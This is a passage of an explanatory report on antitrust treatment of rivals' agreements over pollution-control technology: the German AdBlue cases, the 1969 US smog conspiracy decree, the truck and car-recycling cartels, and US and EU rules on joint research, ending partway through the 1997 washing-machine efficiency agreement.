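The Turkish Competition Authority closed its own investigation of the German carmakers in January 2022 without a fine. According to *The pronouncement of the final decision concerning the investigation about Audi AG*, its board found that agreements on SCR, convertible cars and petrol particle filters were all contrary to Turkish competition law, but that their effects in Turkey were not direct, significant and foreseeable enough for the law to apply. The European Commission had abandoned its own charge over the filters for lack of evidence. The board found nothing wrong with the firms' other cooperation, apart from an agreement on "ACC systems" (presumably adaptive cruise control) that was too old to pursue.

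### The American lawsuits

American car buyers and dealers sued the same companies in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (*In re German Automotive Manufacturers Antitrust Litigation*) and lost without a trial. Their first complaints alleged a conspiracy to slow innovation across the whole car, but gave only two concrete examples: the AdBlue tanks and an agreement that convertible roofs should open and close only below 31 miles per hour. Judge Charles Breyer dismissed these complaints in June 2019 but let the plaintiffs try again, then rejected their second attempt in March 2020.

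The plaintiffs failed even though Breyer accepted that they had plausibly alleged an agreement on both dosing rates and tank sizes, with dates, places, the rank of the managers involved and direct quotations. The buyers argued that the agreement was illegal per se, because rivals who agree to lower quality are in effect agreeing to restrict output. Breyer had endorsed that logic in his earlier ruling, but he did not accept that this agreement necessarily lowered quality. The plaintiffs had acknowledged in their own complaints that fewer injections of AdBlue reduced clogging in the engine, and that smaller tanks left room for other features. In his view, the carmakers might have agreed on a standard they believed was better for customers overall, as firms do when they set technical standards or develop a product jointly. Because of that possibility, he applied the rule of reason.

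The plaintiffs then failed at the first step, because they could not identify a market in which the carmakers had power. A market for German diesels made little sense when the buyers' own complaint described competition from Japanese hybrids. The dealers proposed German luxury cars, and Breyer replied that a Mercedes buyer might well consider a Tesla. Luxury cars in general were a more plausible market, but the dealers put the German firms' share of it at about 50%, and courts in that circuit generally look for 65%. The judge was fairly strict, since *American Express* can allow some leeway on market definition in cases about agreements between competitors.

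He dismissed the case for good in October 2020, as A&O Shearman's *Third Time's Not A Charm* (2020) reports. The dealers appealed, and after the European decision they argued that the fines supported their case, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Told EU Fines Aid German Car Cos. Antitrust MDL*. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit rejected that argument in *In re German Automotive Manufacturers Antitrust Litigation* (2021) because the dealers had not explained how breaches of European law involving cars sold in Europe made it more likely that the firms had broken American law with cars sold in the United States. In a ruling that does not set a precedent, the court upheld the dismissal of claims about steel prices, electric cars and a general pact against innovation. It did not consider whether the AdBlue agreement was unreasonable on its own.

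Neither the two American courts nor the Commission weighed the harm from dirtier exhaust against the benefits of small tanks. Much of the difference in outcome comes from who had to prove what. Breyer gave the carmakers the benefit of the doubt on advantages not yet proved, then required the plaintiffs to show market power. The Commission conceded some of the same advantages but could still impose a fine without measuring any effect.

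It also mattered who brought each case. A public authority can act for everyone who breathes the exhaust, but the American plaintiffs had to show a loss of their own as buyers or dealers. The people harmed by the nitrogen oxides were not parties to the American case.

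## Agreements on when to introduce a technology and what to say about it

Besides agreeing on how well a technology will work, as in the AdBlue case, rivals can agree on when to start selling it or what to tell the public about it. The main American example is the smog case, *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Association*, which the Justice Department filed on 10 January 1969 against General Motors (GM), Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. The Department accused them of agreeing, since 1953, not to compete over equipment that makes cars pollute less. The defendants settled later that year, so no court decided in the government's case whether they had broken the law.

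### The agreement to share patents

In the early 1950s the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit showed that sunlight turns hydrocarbons (unburnt fuel) and nitrogen oxides into the irritating haze over Los Angeles. Cars emitted much of both. California officials pressed the carmakers to act, and the carmakers handed the problem to the Automobile Manufacturers Association, whose members built 99% of American vehicles. Much of what the public knows about the association's work comes from a confidential Justice Department memorandum that Congressman Phil Burton obtained and published in the Congressional Record (1971).

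On 1 July 1955 the carmakers signed a cross-licensing agreement, which they extended in 1960 and 1965. It had four main terms:

- Each company let the others use its pollution-control patents free of royalty.
- If a company bought a patent from an outsider for more than $300, any other company that wanted to use it had to pay a fair share of the cost.
- If a company took a licence from an outsider, the others could have the same licence at the same royalty.
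- An outsider who offered an idea to one company had to let a joint committee of engineers appraise it.

The carmakers made the last term optional in 1957, but a former American Motors engineer testified that the association and his superiors had told him the obligation still applied.

A patent pool like this can speed up progress, because no firm has to design around a rival's patent. Judge Manuel Real held in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1973), a ruling on later private suits, that the agreement was not illegal in itself. The prosecutors objected that it removed the reward for being first. Suppose four carmakers each sell a million cars a year in places that are about to require a new device. A firm that invents the device could charge its three rivals a dollar a car and collect $3 million a year. Under the 1955 agreement it would collect nothing, and its rivals would lose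 nothing by not doing the work themselves.

Outside inventors also had less to gain. A member of the grand jury asked William Scherer, who ran the association's patent department, about an inventor who agrees to a 10-cent royalty with one carmaker. Scherer accepted that 10 cents would then be the maximum royalty from all the others. The juror thought the inventor "is hooked", while Scherer pointed out that the inventor would sell many more devices.

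The companies understood that they were giving up the chance to be first. The secretary of the engineers' committee recorded in 1954 that a firm with a good device could keep quiet and then "scoop" the others, but that the members did not generally favour this. According to the patent committee's minutes of April 1955, the engineers felt that "no one company should be in a position to capitalize upon" its own solution. One Ford engineer was less sure that this cooperation would last. While the lawyers were still studying the antitrust risk, he advised colleagues that "it would not hurt for us to be competitively prepared".

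### The devices that came late

Sharing patents did not by itself delay anything, so to show delay the government relied on evidence that the carmakers had agreed to install equipment only on a common date and had then postponed that date.

The first alleged delay concerned the crankcase, the compartment below the cylinders. Some unburnt gas leaks into it past the pistons, and cars used to vent this gas straight into the air. The remedy was a connection that fed the gas back into the engine, which cost the customer $5 to $10, according to TIME. The carmakers fitted it to cars for California from the 1961 model year and for the rest of the country from 1963. Fifteen states alleged in the State of Washington's *Motion for Leave to File Complaint and Complaint* (1970) that the carmakers could have fitted it to every American car for 1962. They also alleged that at least some manufacturers had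 been willing to do this until all of them agreed in 1961 to wait.

According to the same complaint, the companies agreed in late 1962 and 1963 to delay an improved version that California's pollution board had indicated it would require. Private plaintiffs later argued that this version was possible from the 1961 model year, but that drivers outside California had to wait until 1968 for it.

The last episode concerned exhaust controls. California would require new cars to carry an exhaust device about a year after it had certified two. By early 1964, several companies from outside the car industry were close to certification. *Smog Conspiracy*, Jack Doyle's history on Pop History Dig, describes a March 1964 memorandum in which William Sherman of the association set out how the carmakers might delay the requirement by a year. The Justice Department alleged that executives then told California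 it would be "technologically impossible" to fit exhaust controls to all 1966 models. In June the state approved four outside devices, and on 12 August the carmakers announced that they would meet the 1966 deadline after all. They did so without buying any of the four devices. Chrysler had known since 1957 how to reduce emissions by adjusting the engine, and the others adopted its method or something similar. Most of the outside firms then stopped or shelved their work on catalytic devices.

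These episodes don't all count equally against the carmakers. They began fitting crankcase devices in California two model years before the state required them, as their lawyers pointed out in General Motors' *Brief in Opposition to Motion for Leave to File Complaint* (1970). The 1961 agreement, if the states described it correctly, therefore delayed a voluntary improvement by one year. The 1964 episode looks worse, because what the carmakers had called impossible became possible for them within months of outsiders showing that they could do it. But the episode was partly an attempt to persuade a regulator, which companies may generally do together, and the attempt failed.

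### What the companies kept quiet about

The government also accused the carmakers of restricting publicity about their research. Real found that, under the 1955 agreement, they had promised not to publish development data or offer a finished device to the public unless all of them agreed. According to Pop History Dig, Ford boasted to the press about an exhaust device in 1957, and the other companies rebuked it.

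It is not obvious why a rival would mind Ford's announcement, or what competition there was to suppress. The prosecutors stressed in their own memorandum, in the Congressional Record, that pollution devices do not sell cars, and the carmakers said the same in their defence. If buyers did not care about the devices, the announcement could hardly have taken customers from GM.

The head of GM's fuels department wrote in a letter that exhaust controls made no sense as a business, and that "the only hope of a return on such an investment is possible legislation" requiring them. A carmaker with a working device could show regulators that the technology was feasible. Regulators could then require it of every carmaker, which would give that firm a lead over its rivals. A visitor from the chemical company Du Pont reported in January 1960 that the carmakers would fit a device in California only after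 the state had approved and requested one. The state had less reason to request one as long as no carmaker revealed that it had a working device.

This makes the antitrust case more plausible than it first appears, but also makes the harm harder to measure. The prosecutors would have had to show what one carmaker would have invented without the agreement, when it would have revealed the invention, and how soon a regulator would have acted on it.

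### Why the government sued over cooperation it had encouraged

In the week after the lawsuit, TIME noted that the federal government had itself encouraged the carmakers to develop pollution devices together. GM and the other defendants maintained the whole programme had begun under pressure from California. Lloyd Cutler, who represented the association, told the court he knew of no earlier case "against an industry for cooperating in the exchange of technology" to solve a public health problem.

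Cutler had a point about the research. The carmakers' brief gives the example of finding a workable way to measure exhaust emissions, which the regulators needed as much as the industry did. But the companies could agree on how to measure emissions without agreeing on an installation date, so the government could welcome the joint research and still object to the agreement on timing. The prosecutors also objected to much of the joint research, because they thought each of the large carmakers could afford its own programme.

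The lawsuit began with a complaint from Los Angeles. S. Smith Griswold, who ran air pollution control there, said in a speech in June 1964 that the carmakers' pact seemed to guarantee that none of them would "break ranks". Ralph Nader, then a lawyer starting out as a consumer advocate, told Griswold and the Justice Department that this might be an antitrust offence. In January 1965, the county formally asked the Attorney General to act.

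The Department put evidence before a grand jury for 18 months, and the staff memorandum recommended criminal charges against the four companies, the association and some of their officials. The Department's leadership chose a civil suit instead. According to Pop History Dig, it did so because its existing policy was to prosecute only plainly illegal conduct such as price fixing, and because the four judges who might have received the case all strongly opposed criminal penalties in antitrust matters. The grand jury's foreman later said he believed the jurors would have indicted if the Department had asked.

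The policy was reasonable here because nobody could point to an earlier conviction for holding back a technology without also fixing its price. The judge who approved the settlement called the government's case "a novel and unadjudicated theory". Half a century later, the European Commission cut the AdBlue fines by 20% because of a similar concern about novelty.

### The consent decree

A consent decree is a court order whose terms the two sides negotiate, ending the case without a trial or a finding of guilt. Judge Jesse Curtis entered this one on 29 October 1969. It banned the carmakers from agreeing to delay the installation of pollution equipment, to restrict publicity about their research, to appraise outsiders' patents jointly, or to insist on the same royalty for all. It also barred them from exchanging confidential technical information or taking joint positions before regulators,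 and required them to license the patents in their pool to anyone who asked. The carmakers paid no fine and did not admit any wrongdoing.

The main objection to the decree was that it wouldn't help private plaintiffs win damages. Under the Clayton Act, another federal antitrust statute, they can use a judgment that the government wins at trial as evidence in their own suits for treble damages, but they can't use a consent decree that way. Los Angeles County, New York City, four states and others therefore asked to join the case. In *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1969), the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California refused. It thought most of them wanted to force a trial or extract an admission of liability, and the carmakers had made it clear they would never settle on those terms.

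Many of the objectors had feared that the grand jury's evidence would stay secret permanently, but the court ordered the Justice Department to keep it available to claimants who showed good cause. The U.S. Supreme Court affirmed the decree the following March in *City of New York v. United States* (1970).

Nader also complained that the decree was hard to enforce and that important parts would lapse after ten years.

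### Why the private suits failed

By Pop History Dig's count, 28 states and ten cities and counties sued the carmakers after the settlement. A federal appeals court rejected their claims for damages in June 1973. Farmers with smog-damaged crops, for example, did not trade in the market for pollution equipment, where the carmakers had allegedly suppressed competition. The court left open whether a judge could order another remedy.

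The plaintiffs mainly asked the carmakers to fit pollution controls, at their own expense, to cars they had already sold. Some also asked for help with public transport and for computer systems to speed up traffic. Judge Real assumed for the sake of argument that the companies had agreed to delay devices that were ready or nearly ready, but he still dismissed 34 suits in 1973.

In his view, courts may use antitrust law only to restore competition, and the plaintiffs had conceded that the carmakers were by then "competing like crazy" over pollution control. The smog came from the sale of polluting cars, and nobody claimed that the companies had conspired over those sales. Any wrong they had done was a public nuisance, for which the law had other remedies.

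Real was probably right about the remedy. Replacing equipment on millions of used cars would have cleaned the air, but it would not have made GM compete harder with Ford. The plaintiffs also weakened their case by not trying to prove a specific delay in the development of devices. His distinction between the car and its exhaust is less convincing. A pollution device is part of the car, and rivals who agree to leave it out have agreed on the quality of what they sell. The European Commission took that view of AdBlue tanks.

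### The dispute over relaxing the decree

In August 1981, under the Reagan administration, the Justice Department and the carmakers agreed not to renew the parts of the decree that were due to lapse. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected. Curtis (1981), in *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc*, set the agreement aside because Congress now required the Department to explain any change to a settlement and invite public comments before making it, and the Department had not done so. He also ordered the carmakers to disclose their communications with federal officials about relaxing the decree.

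The delay lasted about a year. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) then loosened most of the restrictions:

| Conduct | Under the 1982 decree |
|---|---|
| Agreeing to delay installation, or to limit each firm's choice of date | Still banned |
| Agreeing not to file individual statements with regulators | Banned |
| Filing a joint statement with regulators | Allowed |
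| Otherwise lawful joint research | Expressly allowed |
| Restricting publicity about research | Allowed if the firm sent the Department a copy of the agreement |
| Appraising outsiders' patents jointly, or insisting on equal royalties | Allowed on the same condition |

A copy sent to the Department gave no immunity, since the government could still sue over the agreement. The decree expired after five years.

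By 1982, the government was willing to tolerate almost everything in the original programme except the common date for introducing the technology. It was moving towards a friendlier view of joint research, which Congress wrote into law two years later. Agreements to keep quiet were also no longer banned, which is surprising because secrecy had helped the carmakers control the timing.

The practice may have continued after the decree. Nader's 1999 column *Smelly Business* cited a New York Times report in which car executives described a "gentleman's agreement" among the Detroit companies not to compete on environmental issues. Ford had annoyed the others by repeatedly going beyond federal rules. The executives were anonymous and no case followed, so this is weak evidence of an agreement, but it does suggest that at least one carmaker saw some advantage in being cleaner than the law required.

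### The truck makers' common dates

In July 2016 the European Commission fined four truck makers, Volvo (including Renault Trucks), Daimler, Iveco and DAF, a total of €2.93 billion. MAN paid no fine because it had reported the cartel. Scania refused to settle, and the Commission fined it €880 million in 2017, a decision the EU's courts upheld.

From 1997 to 2011, the companies coordinated their list prices for medium and heavy trucks. They also coordinated when to introduce the technology needed for each new European emission standard, from Euro III to Euro VI, and how to pass the cost on to customers. At a meeting in April 1998, for example, they agreed not to offer Euro III trucks before the law made them compulsory, and they settled on a range for the extra charge. The Commission did not accuse them of evading the standards, but they could all comply on time and still be guilty because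 they had agreed not to comply earlier.

The two parts of this agreement supported each other. If DAF had launched a cleaner truck a year early, it would have had to price the new engine while its rivals still sold the old one. Customers could have compared the two engines and decided what the improvement was worth. When every manufacturer changes over at the same time, customers can't buy the old model from someone else, and a common surcharge is much easier to maintain.

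Truck buyers also had stronger reasons than car buyers to want cleaner engines early. They are businesses that calculate running costs, and from 2005 Germany charged cleaner trucks lower motorway tolls. A haulier who could have bought a Euro V truck before the deadline might have saved money on every trip.

The companies also fixed prices, so we can infer little from the size of the fines about how heavily the Commission would have punished an agreement on dates alone. The AdBlue decision is better evidence that it would have punished such an agreement, since that case involved no price fixing.

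### The agreement not to advertise recycling

On 1 April 2025 the Commission fined 15 carmakers and the European Automobile Manufacturers' Association about €458 million over the recycling of old cars. Volkswagen received the largest fine, nearly €128 million. Mercedes-Benz, formerly Daimler, had again reported a cartel it belonged to and again paid nothing. All the companies admitted their part and settled. On the same day, Britain's competition authority fined ten manufacturers and two trade bodies about £78 million for related conduct.

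The cartel ran from 2002 to 2017. The carmakers agreed not to pay firms for dismantling old cars, which they considered profitable enough without their money. This was close to an ordinary buyers' cartel that set the price at zero. They also agreed not to advertise how much of a car could be recycled, recovered or reused, or how much recycled material went into a new one.

EU law set minimum targets for recycling, and a carmaker that exceeded them might have wanted to advertise this. The Commission concluded that the companies wanted to keep buyers from considering recycling when choosing a car, so that there would be less pressure to exceed the legal requirements. The British authority also objected to an understanding that no carmaker would advertise a recyclability figure above the 85% minimum.

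This resembles the publicity clause in the smog case, but the American carmakers had reason to keep their progress from regulators, who might have made it compulsory, while the European carmakers kept theirs from customers, who might have asked for more of it. Both agreements formally left each firm free to improve its product, but gave it less reason to spend money on doing so.

The carmakers could have argued that recyclability figures mislead people, but that would have been a poor reason for all of them to stop publishing the figures. A car may be 95% recyclable in theory and still end up mostly as waste if the scrapyard lacks the right equipment. This is a fair reason to agree on how to calculate the figure, and an international standard for doing so has existed since 2002.

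### The cost of moving first

The best defence of a common date is that the first firm to adopt a clean technology pays for it while its rivals do not. The carmakers said in their 1970 brief that pollution devices raised the cost of a car and affected its engine without making the car easier to sell. At $10 a car, a company selling a million cars a year would have spent $10 million annually that its competitors did not. If it had raised its prices to cover the cost, some of its customers would have bought dirtier cars from other companies.

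Each carmaker might therefore be willing to fit the device only if the others did too. In that case, competition would keep the device off the market, and an agreement on a date could introduce it sooner. This is a serious argument, and it is strongest for pollution controls, because most of the benefit goes to people other than the buyer.

But the fear of being undercut supports only an agreement to introduce a technology by a certain date, not an agreement to withhold it until then. If the American carmakers had promised one another in 1961 to put a crankcase device in every car by the 1963 model year, none of them would have had to fear being undercut for long, and any of them could still have moved in 1962. The states alleged that the carmakers instead agreed that nobody outside California would get one before 1963. A firm afraid of moving first would have waited without such a ban. The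 ban affects only a firm that would otherwise have gone ahead, and the states alleged that there was at least one.

Even an agreement that sets only a latest date for introducing a device does some harm. Every firm must pay for the device, including one that is a year away from a cheaper solution, and customers lose the option of a cheaper car. A regulator can impose the same date with fewer problems, because the rule also binds firms outside the agreement and someone other than the sellers decides whether the benefit is worth the price. California did this for exhaust controls and the EU for trucks. Once a legal deadline applied to all the truck makers, the cost of moving first could not justify also agreeing with each other to wait until that deadline.

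Regulators are not always ready to act, however, and they depend on companies to tell them what is feasible. The carmakers began their joint programme before either California or the federal government had regulated exhaust emissions. Without regulation, a voluntary agreement on the latest date for introducing a costly improvement may be the only way to get it into every car. The carmakers could have argued this more convincingly if they had not also agreed to restrict what the public could learn about their progress.

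No court has ruled on an agreement about timing alone, so the law has answered the argument only indirectly. The smog defendants and the AdBlue carmakers settled, and Scania's appeal concerned a cartel that also fixed prices. Under the rule of reason, a carmaker might claim that a common date helped competition by creating a market for the devices, though none had to prove it. In Europe, a ban on early adoption would probably fail the indispensability test if a deadline for adoption would achieve the same purpose.

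A promise not to go first could make sense in one situation, where two firms would each prefer to wait but launch early because each expects the other to do so. A mutual promise would then change what both firms do. It would benefit others only if the early product is worse than no product, for instance because it is dangerous. There is little reason to think this was true of the $10 valve, which the carmakers were already fitting in California.

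## Joint research and the US laws that protect it

When a court relaxed the smog decree in 1982, it expressly allowed the carmakers to do lawful research together. Two years later Congress gave joint research in every industry some protection, which it later extended to joint production and to the bodies that write technical standards. These laws require courts to judge the conduct they cover under the rule of reason, and they cut treble damages to actual damages for ventures that notify the government, but they don't give a full exemption from antitrust law.

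### Why competitors do research together

A firm that pays for research rarely keeps all the benefit. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE, 2026) points out that rivals also gain when they read the published findings, take the new product apart, hire the researchers or build on the idea. Firms therefore tend to spend less on research than would be best for society.

Suppose a study of burner corrosion would cost €60 million. It would be worth €50 million to each of the two boiler makers, Alder and Birch, whichever of them paid for it, because neither could keep the results from the other. Neither will pay for the study alone, since a firm that did so would lose €10 million. If they split the cost, each pays €30 million and comes out €20 million ahead.

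When firms can keep their results secret, they may duplicate each other's research. Alder and Birch might each spend €60 million to learn the same thing, and a joint project would halve the total. But a second laboratory can also raise the chance of success. If each laboratory has an independent 50% chance of solving the problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 75%, and a single joint laboratory would have to be much better than either to match that. In its 2023 guidelines on agreements between competitors, the European Commission similarly says that dropping a research project saves the firms money but is unlikely to help consumers unless products arrive sooner or the remaining research is more likely to succeed.

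ICLE, which was arguing for looser rules, cites an economic model in which cooperation on research can raise total welfare, and studies of European manufacturers that link cooperation to higher research spending. That link does not establish that cooperation raises spending, because firms with large research budgets also have more to offer a partner. The case for cooperation is strongest where the partners have different skills and could not do the work separately.

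### What the 1984 Act guarantees

In the *National Cooperative Research Act of 1984*, the U.S. Congress defined a joint research and development venture as any group of activities by two or more persons for one or more of these purposes:

- theoretical analysis, experimentation or systematic study
- developing or testing basic engineering techniques
- turning findings into experimental or demonstration models, such as prototypes
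- collecting, exchanging and analysing research information

The members can run a laboratory together, keep its work confidential, and patent and license the results.

A court may not condemn such a venture per se and must instead judge the members' conduct by its reasonableness, taking into account "all relevant factors affecting competition", including the effect on competition in research itself. This protection also applies under state antitrust laws, and the members don't have to notify anyone to benefit from it. It matters because few plaintiffs win under the rule of reason, and because it makes criminal charges much less likely.

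Felstead (2025) notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the definition of a venture seems wide enough to include informal cooperation, but that the guarantee covers only a person "making or performing a contract" to carry one out. Engineers from two firms who start helping each other without a contract might therefore fall outside it.

Courts would probably have applied the rule of reason to most genuine joint research anyway. Congress suggested this in 1993, when it found that the antitrust laws "may have been mistakenly perceived" as an obstacle to useful cooperation.

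 That finding, in the *National Cooperative Production Amendments of 1993*, suggests that Congress wanted to reassure firms as much as to change the law.

The Act doesn't stop the government from suing or a private plaintiff from asking for an injunction. But it discourages weak claims by letting a defendant who wins recover its legal costs if the claim was frivolous, unreasonable, without foundation or in bad faith.

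### Notification and damages

To limit the damages they might owe, the members must notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing a written agreement. They must disclose their identities and the venture's nature and objectives. One of the agencies then has 30 days to publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The notice names the members and describes the planned work in general terms. Everything else in the notification stays confidential. The members must also report any change in membership within 90 days.

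Suppose a venture unlawfully delays a cheaper component and costs a manufacturer $100 million. The manufacturer could recover $300 million if the venture had not filed a notification, or $100 million plus interest and legal costs if it had. Interest normally runs from the injury to the judgment, so five years at a simple rate of 4% would add $20 million.

The difference can decide whether a project goes ahead. If the members expect to earn $20 million from it and think they have a 10% chance of losing such a suit, their expected damages (excluding interest) are $30 million without notification and $10 million with it.

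Limiting plaintiffs to actual damages also weakens deterrence. If victims discover and prove only one violation in three, treble damages make violators pay, on average, roughly the amount of harm they caused, while actual damages make them pay a third of it. The published notice partly offsets this, because potential plaintiffs can learn from it which firms are working together and on what.

The cap applies only if the harmful conduct falls within what the members disclosed and the plaintiff sued after the notification took effect. A venture that breaks an earlier court order against the same conduct loses the cap. The agencies don't approve a venture when they publish its notice, and the venture can't use their response to the notification as evidence that it is lawful. A business review letter, by contrast, states whether the Justice Department intends to challenge an arrangement.

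### What the definition leaves out

The 1984 Act excluded three groups of activities from the definition of a venture. The current text, the *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993*, has eight exclusions:

| Activity outside the definition | Exception |
|---|---|
| Exchanging information on costs, sales, profits, prices, marketing or distribution | The venture reasonably requires it |
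| Restricting or requiring what members market, distribute or provide | Sharing out the venture's own products among members, or licensing its inventions |
| Restricting or requiring members' other research, or the sale or sharing of outside inventions | Protection against misuse of members' confidential contributions or the venture's results reasonably requires it |
| Allocating a market with a competitor | None |
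| Exchanging information on production outside the venture | The venture reasonably requires it |
| Restricting or requiring production outside the venture | None |
| Using existing facilities for joint production | The venture makes a new product or uses a new technology |
| Any other limit on members' activities | The venture reasonably requires it |

Ordinary antitrust law applies to any activity on this list. The activity is not automatically illegal, but the venture's members risk treble damages and, for some agreements, the per se rule. On a plain reading, the rest of the venture keeps its protection.

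If Alder and Birch develop a burner together, they can share test results. They can probably also compare what they pay for steel if they need those figures to choose between two designs. They have no such reason to exchange the prices they plan to charge next winter. An agreement on a common launch date would fall outside the definition even if the venture reasonably required it, because the exclusion for marketing has no exception for such needs. For the same reason, the Act would not have protected the common installation date in the smog case. The definition would probably also have excluded an agreement on the size of the AdBlue tanks that each carmaker fitted to its own cars, because that would be a restriction on production.

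The exception for limits on other research is narrow. Suppose Birch contributes a secret alloy. Alder might reasonably promise not to start a competing alloy project for two years, because otherwise Birch could hardly tell whether Alder's engineers were using its secret. A promise by Alder to give up its work on heat pumps would fall outside the definition, because that work has nothing to do with the alloy.

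An ancillary restraint is a limit on competition that is reasonably necessary to a legitimate joint project. Courts can accept such restraints for many reasons, so a promise that falls outside the Act might still be lawful under ordinary antitrust law.

### Production and standards bodies

Until 1993, the protection ended roughly at the prototype. Firms that had developed a component together and wanted to build it in a shared factory had to rely on ordinary antitrust law. The 1993 amendments added production to the list of purposes. The exclusion for existing facilities stops competitors from claiming protection for combining factories they already have.

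Congress gave production ventures the cap on damages only if their main facilities are in the United States. Every company that controls a member must also be American, or come from a country whose law treats American firms no worse than its own in such ventures. Courts still judge a venture that fails these conditions under the rule of reason, but it may have to pay treble damages.

The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 extended both protections to organisations that develop voluntary technical standards. To qualify, an organisation needs open procedures, a balance of interests, due process, a right of appeal and decisions by consensus. The Act does not protect price fixing or market division. According to the Department of Justice, Congress had concluded that the threat of treble damages was leading these organisations to restrict their work. Congress thought they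 would seldom lose an antitrust case, but noted that they had little money to defend themselves.

The firms that help write the standard don't get this protection. If engineers from several boiler makers used a standards committee to shut out a competitor's safer burner, the organisation could limit its liability to the competitor's actual loss, but the boiler makers could still owe three times that amount. Congress drew this distinction because the members may gain a great deal from an antitrust violation and the organisation gains nothing.

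### Whether the laws led to more joint research

Foreign competition was a large part of the motive for these laws. The 1993 amendments refer to the country's ability "to compete in world markets", and American manufacturers were then particularly worried about Japan. Two of the best-known research groups came from industries with strong Japanese rivals. American chipmakers founded SEMATECH in 1987, and GM, Ford and Chrysler founded the United States Council for Automotive Research in 1992.

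The existence of such groups doesn't show that the laws created them, because firms that would have cooperated anyway also had good reason to seek the protection. Congress asked the Attorney General to list the notified ventures, and any government cases against them, each year for six years. Such lists can show how many firms used the procedure, but not how many would not have cooperated without it.

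Forty years after the first Act, businesses still complain of uncertainty. Under joint guidelines issued in 2000, the Justice Department and the FTC presumed a research venture lawful if at least three other independent efforts could compete with it. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 and asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, recounts this history in its *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) and wants the presumption restored. ICLE maintains that the main harm from this uncertainty is that firms narrow, delay or abandon projects. That is plausible but hard to check, because firms seldom announce the ventures they decided not to form.

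### The European research exemption

In the EU, a research agreement that meets set conditions is lawful under Article 101 without further assessment. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/1066* creates this "block exemption", which covers a whole category of agreements at once. It rests on the assumption that such agreements normally meet the four conditions of Article 101(3). The members check for themselves whether they qualify, without notifying anyone.

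For competitors, the main condition is a combined market share of no more than 25% when they sign, a limit the American Act does not have. The relevant market is the one for existing products that the research could improve or replace. Two boiler makers with 14% and 9% would meet the condition, but adding a third with 5% would put them over the limit. Competitors above the limit have to justify their agreement individually, though the Commission does not presume it to be illegal. The three German groups in the AdBlue case took about half of their industry's sales revenue, so carmakers of that size probably could not use the exemption for a similar project today.

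No ceiling applies if the members do not compete in an existing market that the research could affect. This includes research into an entirely new kind of product, such as the first vaccine against a virus, and early research not yet closely related to any product.

The exemption lasts as long as the research. If the members also exploit the results together, it continues for seven years after the product first goes on sale, and for longer if their share stays at or below 25%. If a product went on sale in January 2024 and the members' share first rose above 25% in 2032, they would keep the exemption until the end of 2034. The regulation expires on 30 June 2035, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *The new block exemption regulation and horizontal guidelines* (2023).

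All members must have full access to the final results for further research, and normally for commercial use as well. The European Commission also lists "hardcore" restrictions, any one of which costs the entire agreement its exemption. They include:

- limits on members' research in unconnected fields, or in the same or a connected field once the project is over
- limits on output or sales, apart from some that belong to joint production or distribution
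- fixing the prices that outside customers pay, with a similar exception for joint distribution
- limits on selling to customers who approach a member unasked

This is harsher than the American Act, under which an excluded activity seems to lose only its own protection. But the European rules let members agree not to research the same subject independently during the project, whereas the American Act protects such a promise only where it is needed to prevent the misuse of confidential information.

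The Commission can withdraw the exemption from a particular agreement, but only for the future. In one of its hypothetical examples, two companies are each about 18 months from selling an entirely new electronic component, and nobody else is developing anything similar. They agree to finish one prototype together in less than a year and abandon the other. The exemption covers them because no market for the component exists yet, but the Commission might withdraw it because it thinks the deal is likely to restrict competition in innovation. It would also have to show that the agreement fails at least one condition of Article 101(3), and the earlier launch would count in the companies' favour.

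### Could an agreement not to do research qualify?

Laws that protect joint research do not easily cover an agreement to do no research. The American Act defines a venture by purposes such as experimentation and testing, and two firms that only agree to stop research are doing neither. The Act's exclusions would also rule out a promise to limit other research or production. Felstead thinks the Act may not cover a pause in AI development for this reason, and proposes amending it. The European regulation also requires actual research. The European Commission's guidelines treat an agreement as a restriction by object if it is presented as joint research but its main purpose is to restrict technical development, and they cite the AdBlue case as an example.

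But joint research often requires a firm to stop some of its own work. When two firms divide a project, each leaves part of it to the other. The European definition expressly allows this, and the Commission's example goes further by including an abandoned prototype. A promise not to pursue a line of research can therefore be part of a protected venture if the venture carries out research of its own.

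A pause that serves the joint work is a harder case. Suppose Alder and Birch set up a team to find a reliable test for carbon monoxide leaks, and agree to stop developing the leaky burner until the team succeeds. The American Act plainly covers the team. The firms could argue that the suspended work is also part of the venture. This argument would be stronger if they had moved their whole burner programme into a joint laboratory, because a laboratory has to do its experiments in some order. A plaintiff would reply that each firm had given up research it could have done on its own, for a reason unrelated to confidential information.

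In Europe, a promise not to work on the burner independently during the project would not by itself forfeit the exemption, provided the firms were small enough or the product new enough. If the firms also promised to withhold finished burners from sale, that would probably count as limiting sales, and the whole agreement would lose the exemption. In the United States, the promise to withhold burners would fall outside the Act, and a court could consider whether it was illegal per se.

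## Agreements to do better than the law requires

Rivals can also agree to give up a dirty or unsafe product instead of holding back a clean or safe one. Customers then lose only the worse option, but the firms have still agreed on something they would otherwise compete over. In 2009 the German carmakers in the AdBlue case began agreeing on tanks too small to allow much more cleaning than the law required. In 1997, by contrast, Europe's washing-machine makers agreed to stop selling machines that the law still allowed, and the European Commission approved the agreement.

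### The washing-machine agreement

In the 1990s, EU labels graded the energy efficiency of washing machines from A (best) to G. On 24 September 1997, members of the appliance makers' association CECED agreed to stop making or importing machines in classes E, F and G after the end of 1997 and class D after the end of 1999, with exceptions for very small machines and a few other types. They also promised to help bring the average energy use of all their machines down to 0.24 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of washing by the end of 2000.

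The companies held about 90% of the market, and later signatories raised this to 95%, according to the Spanish edition of the European Commission's decision, *Decisión de la Comisión de 24 de enero de 1999* (2000). The year in that title is almost certainly a misprint, because the text cites a regulation of June 1999. The EESC (2004), an EU advisory body, dates the decision to 24 January 2000 in its summary of the agreement.

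The four lowest classes made up only 10–11% of the machines sold in 1997, but they included 1,718 of the 2,730 models on offer in 1995. They were more than a third of production for some large manufacturers.

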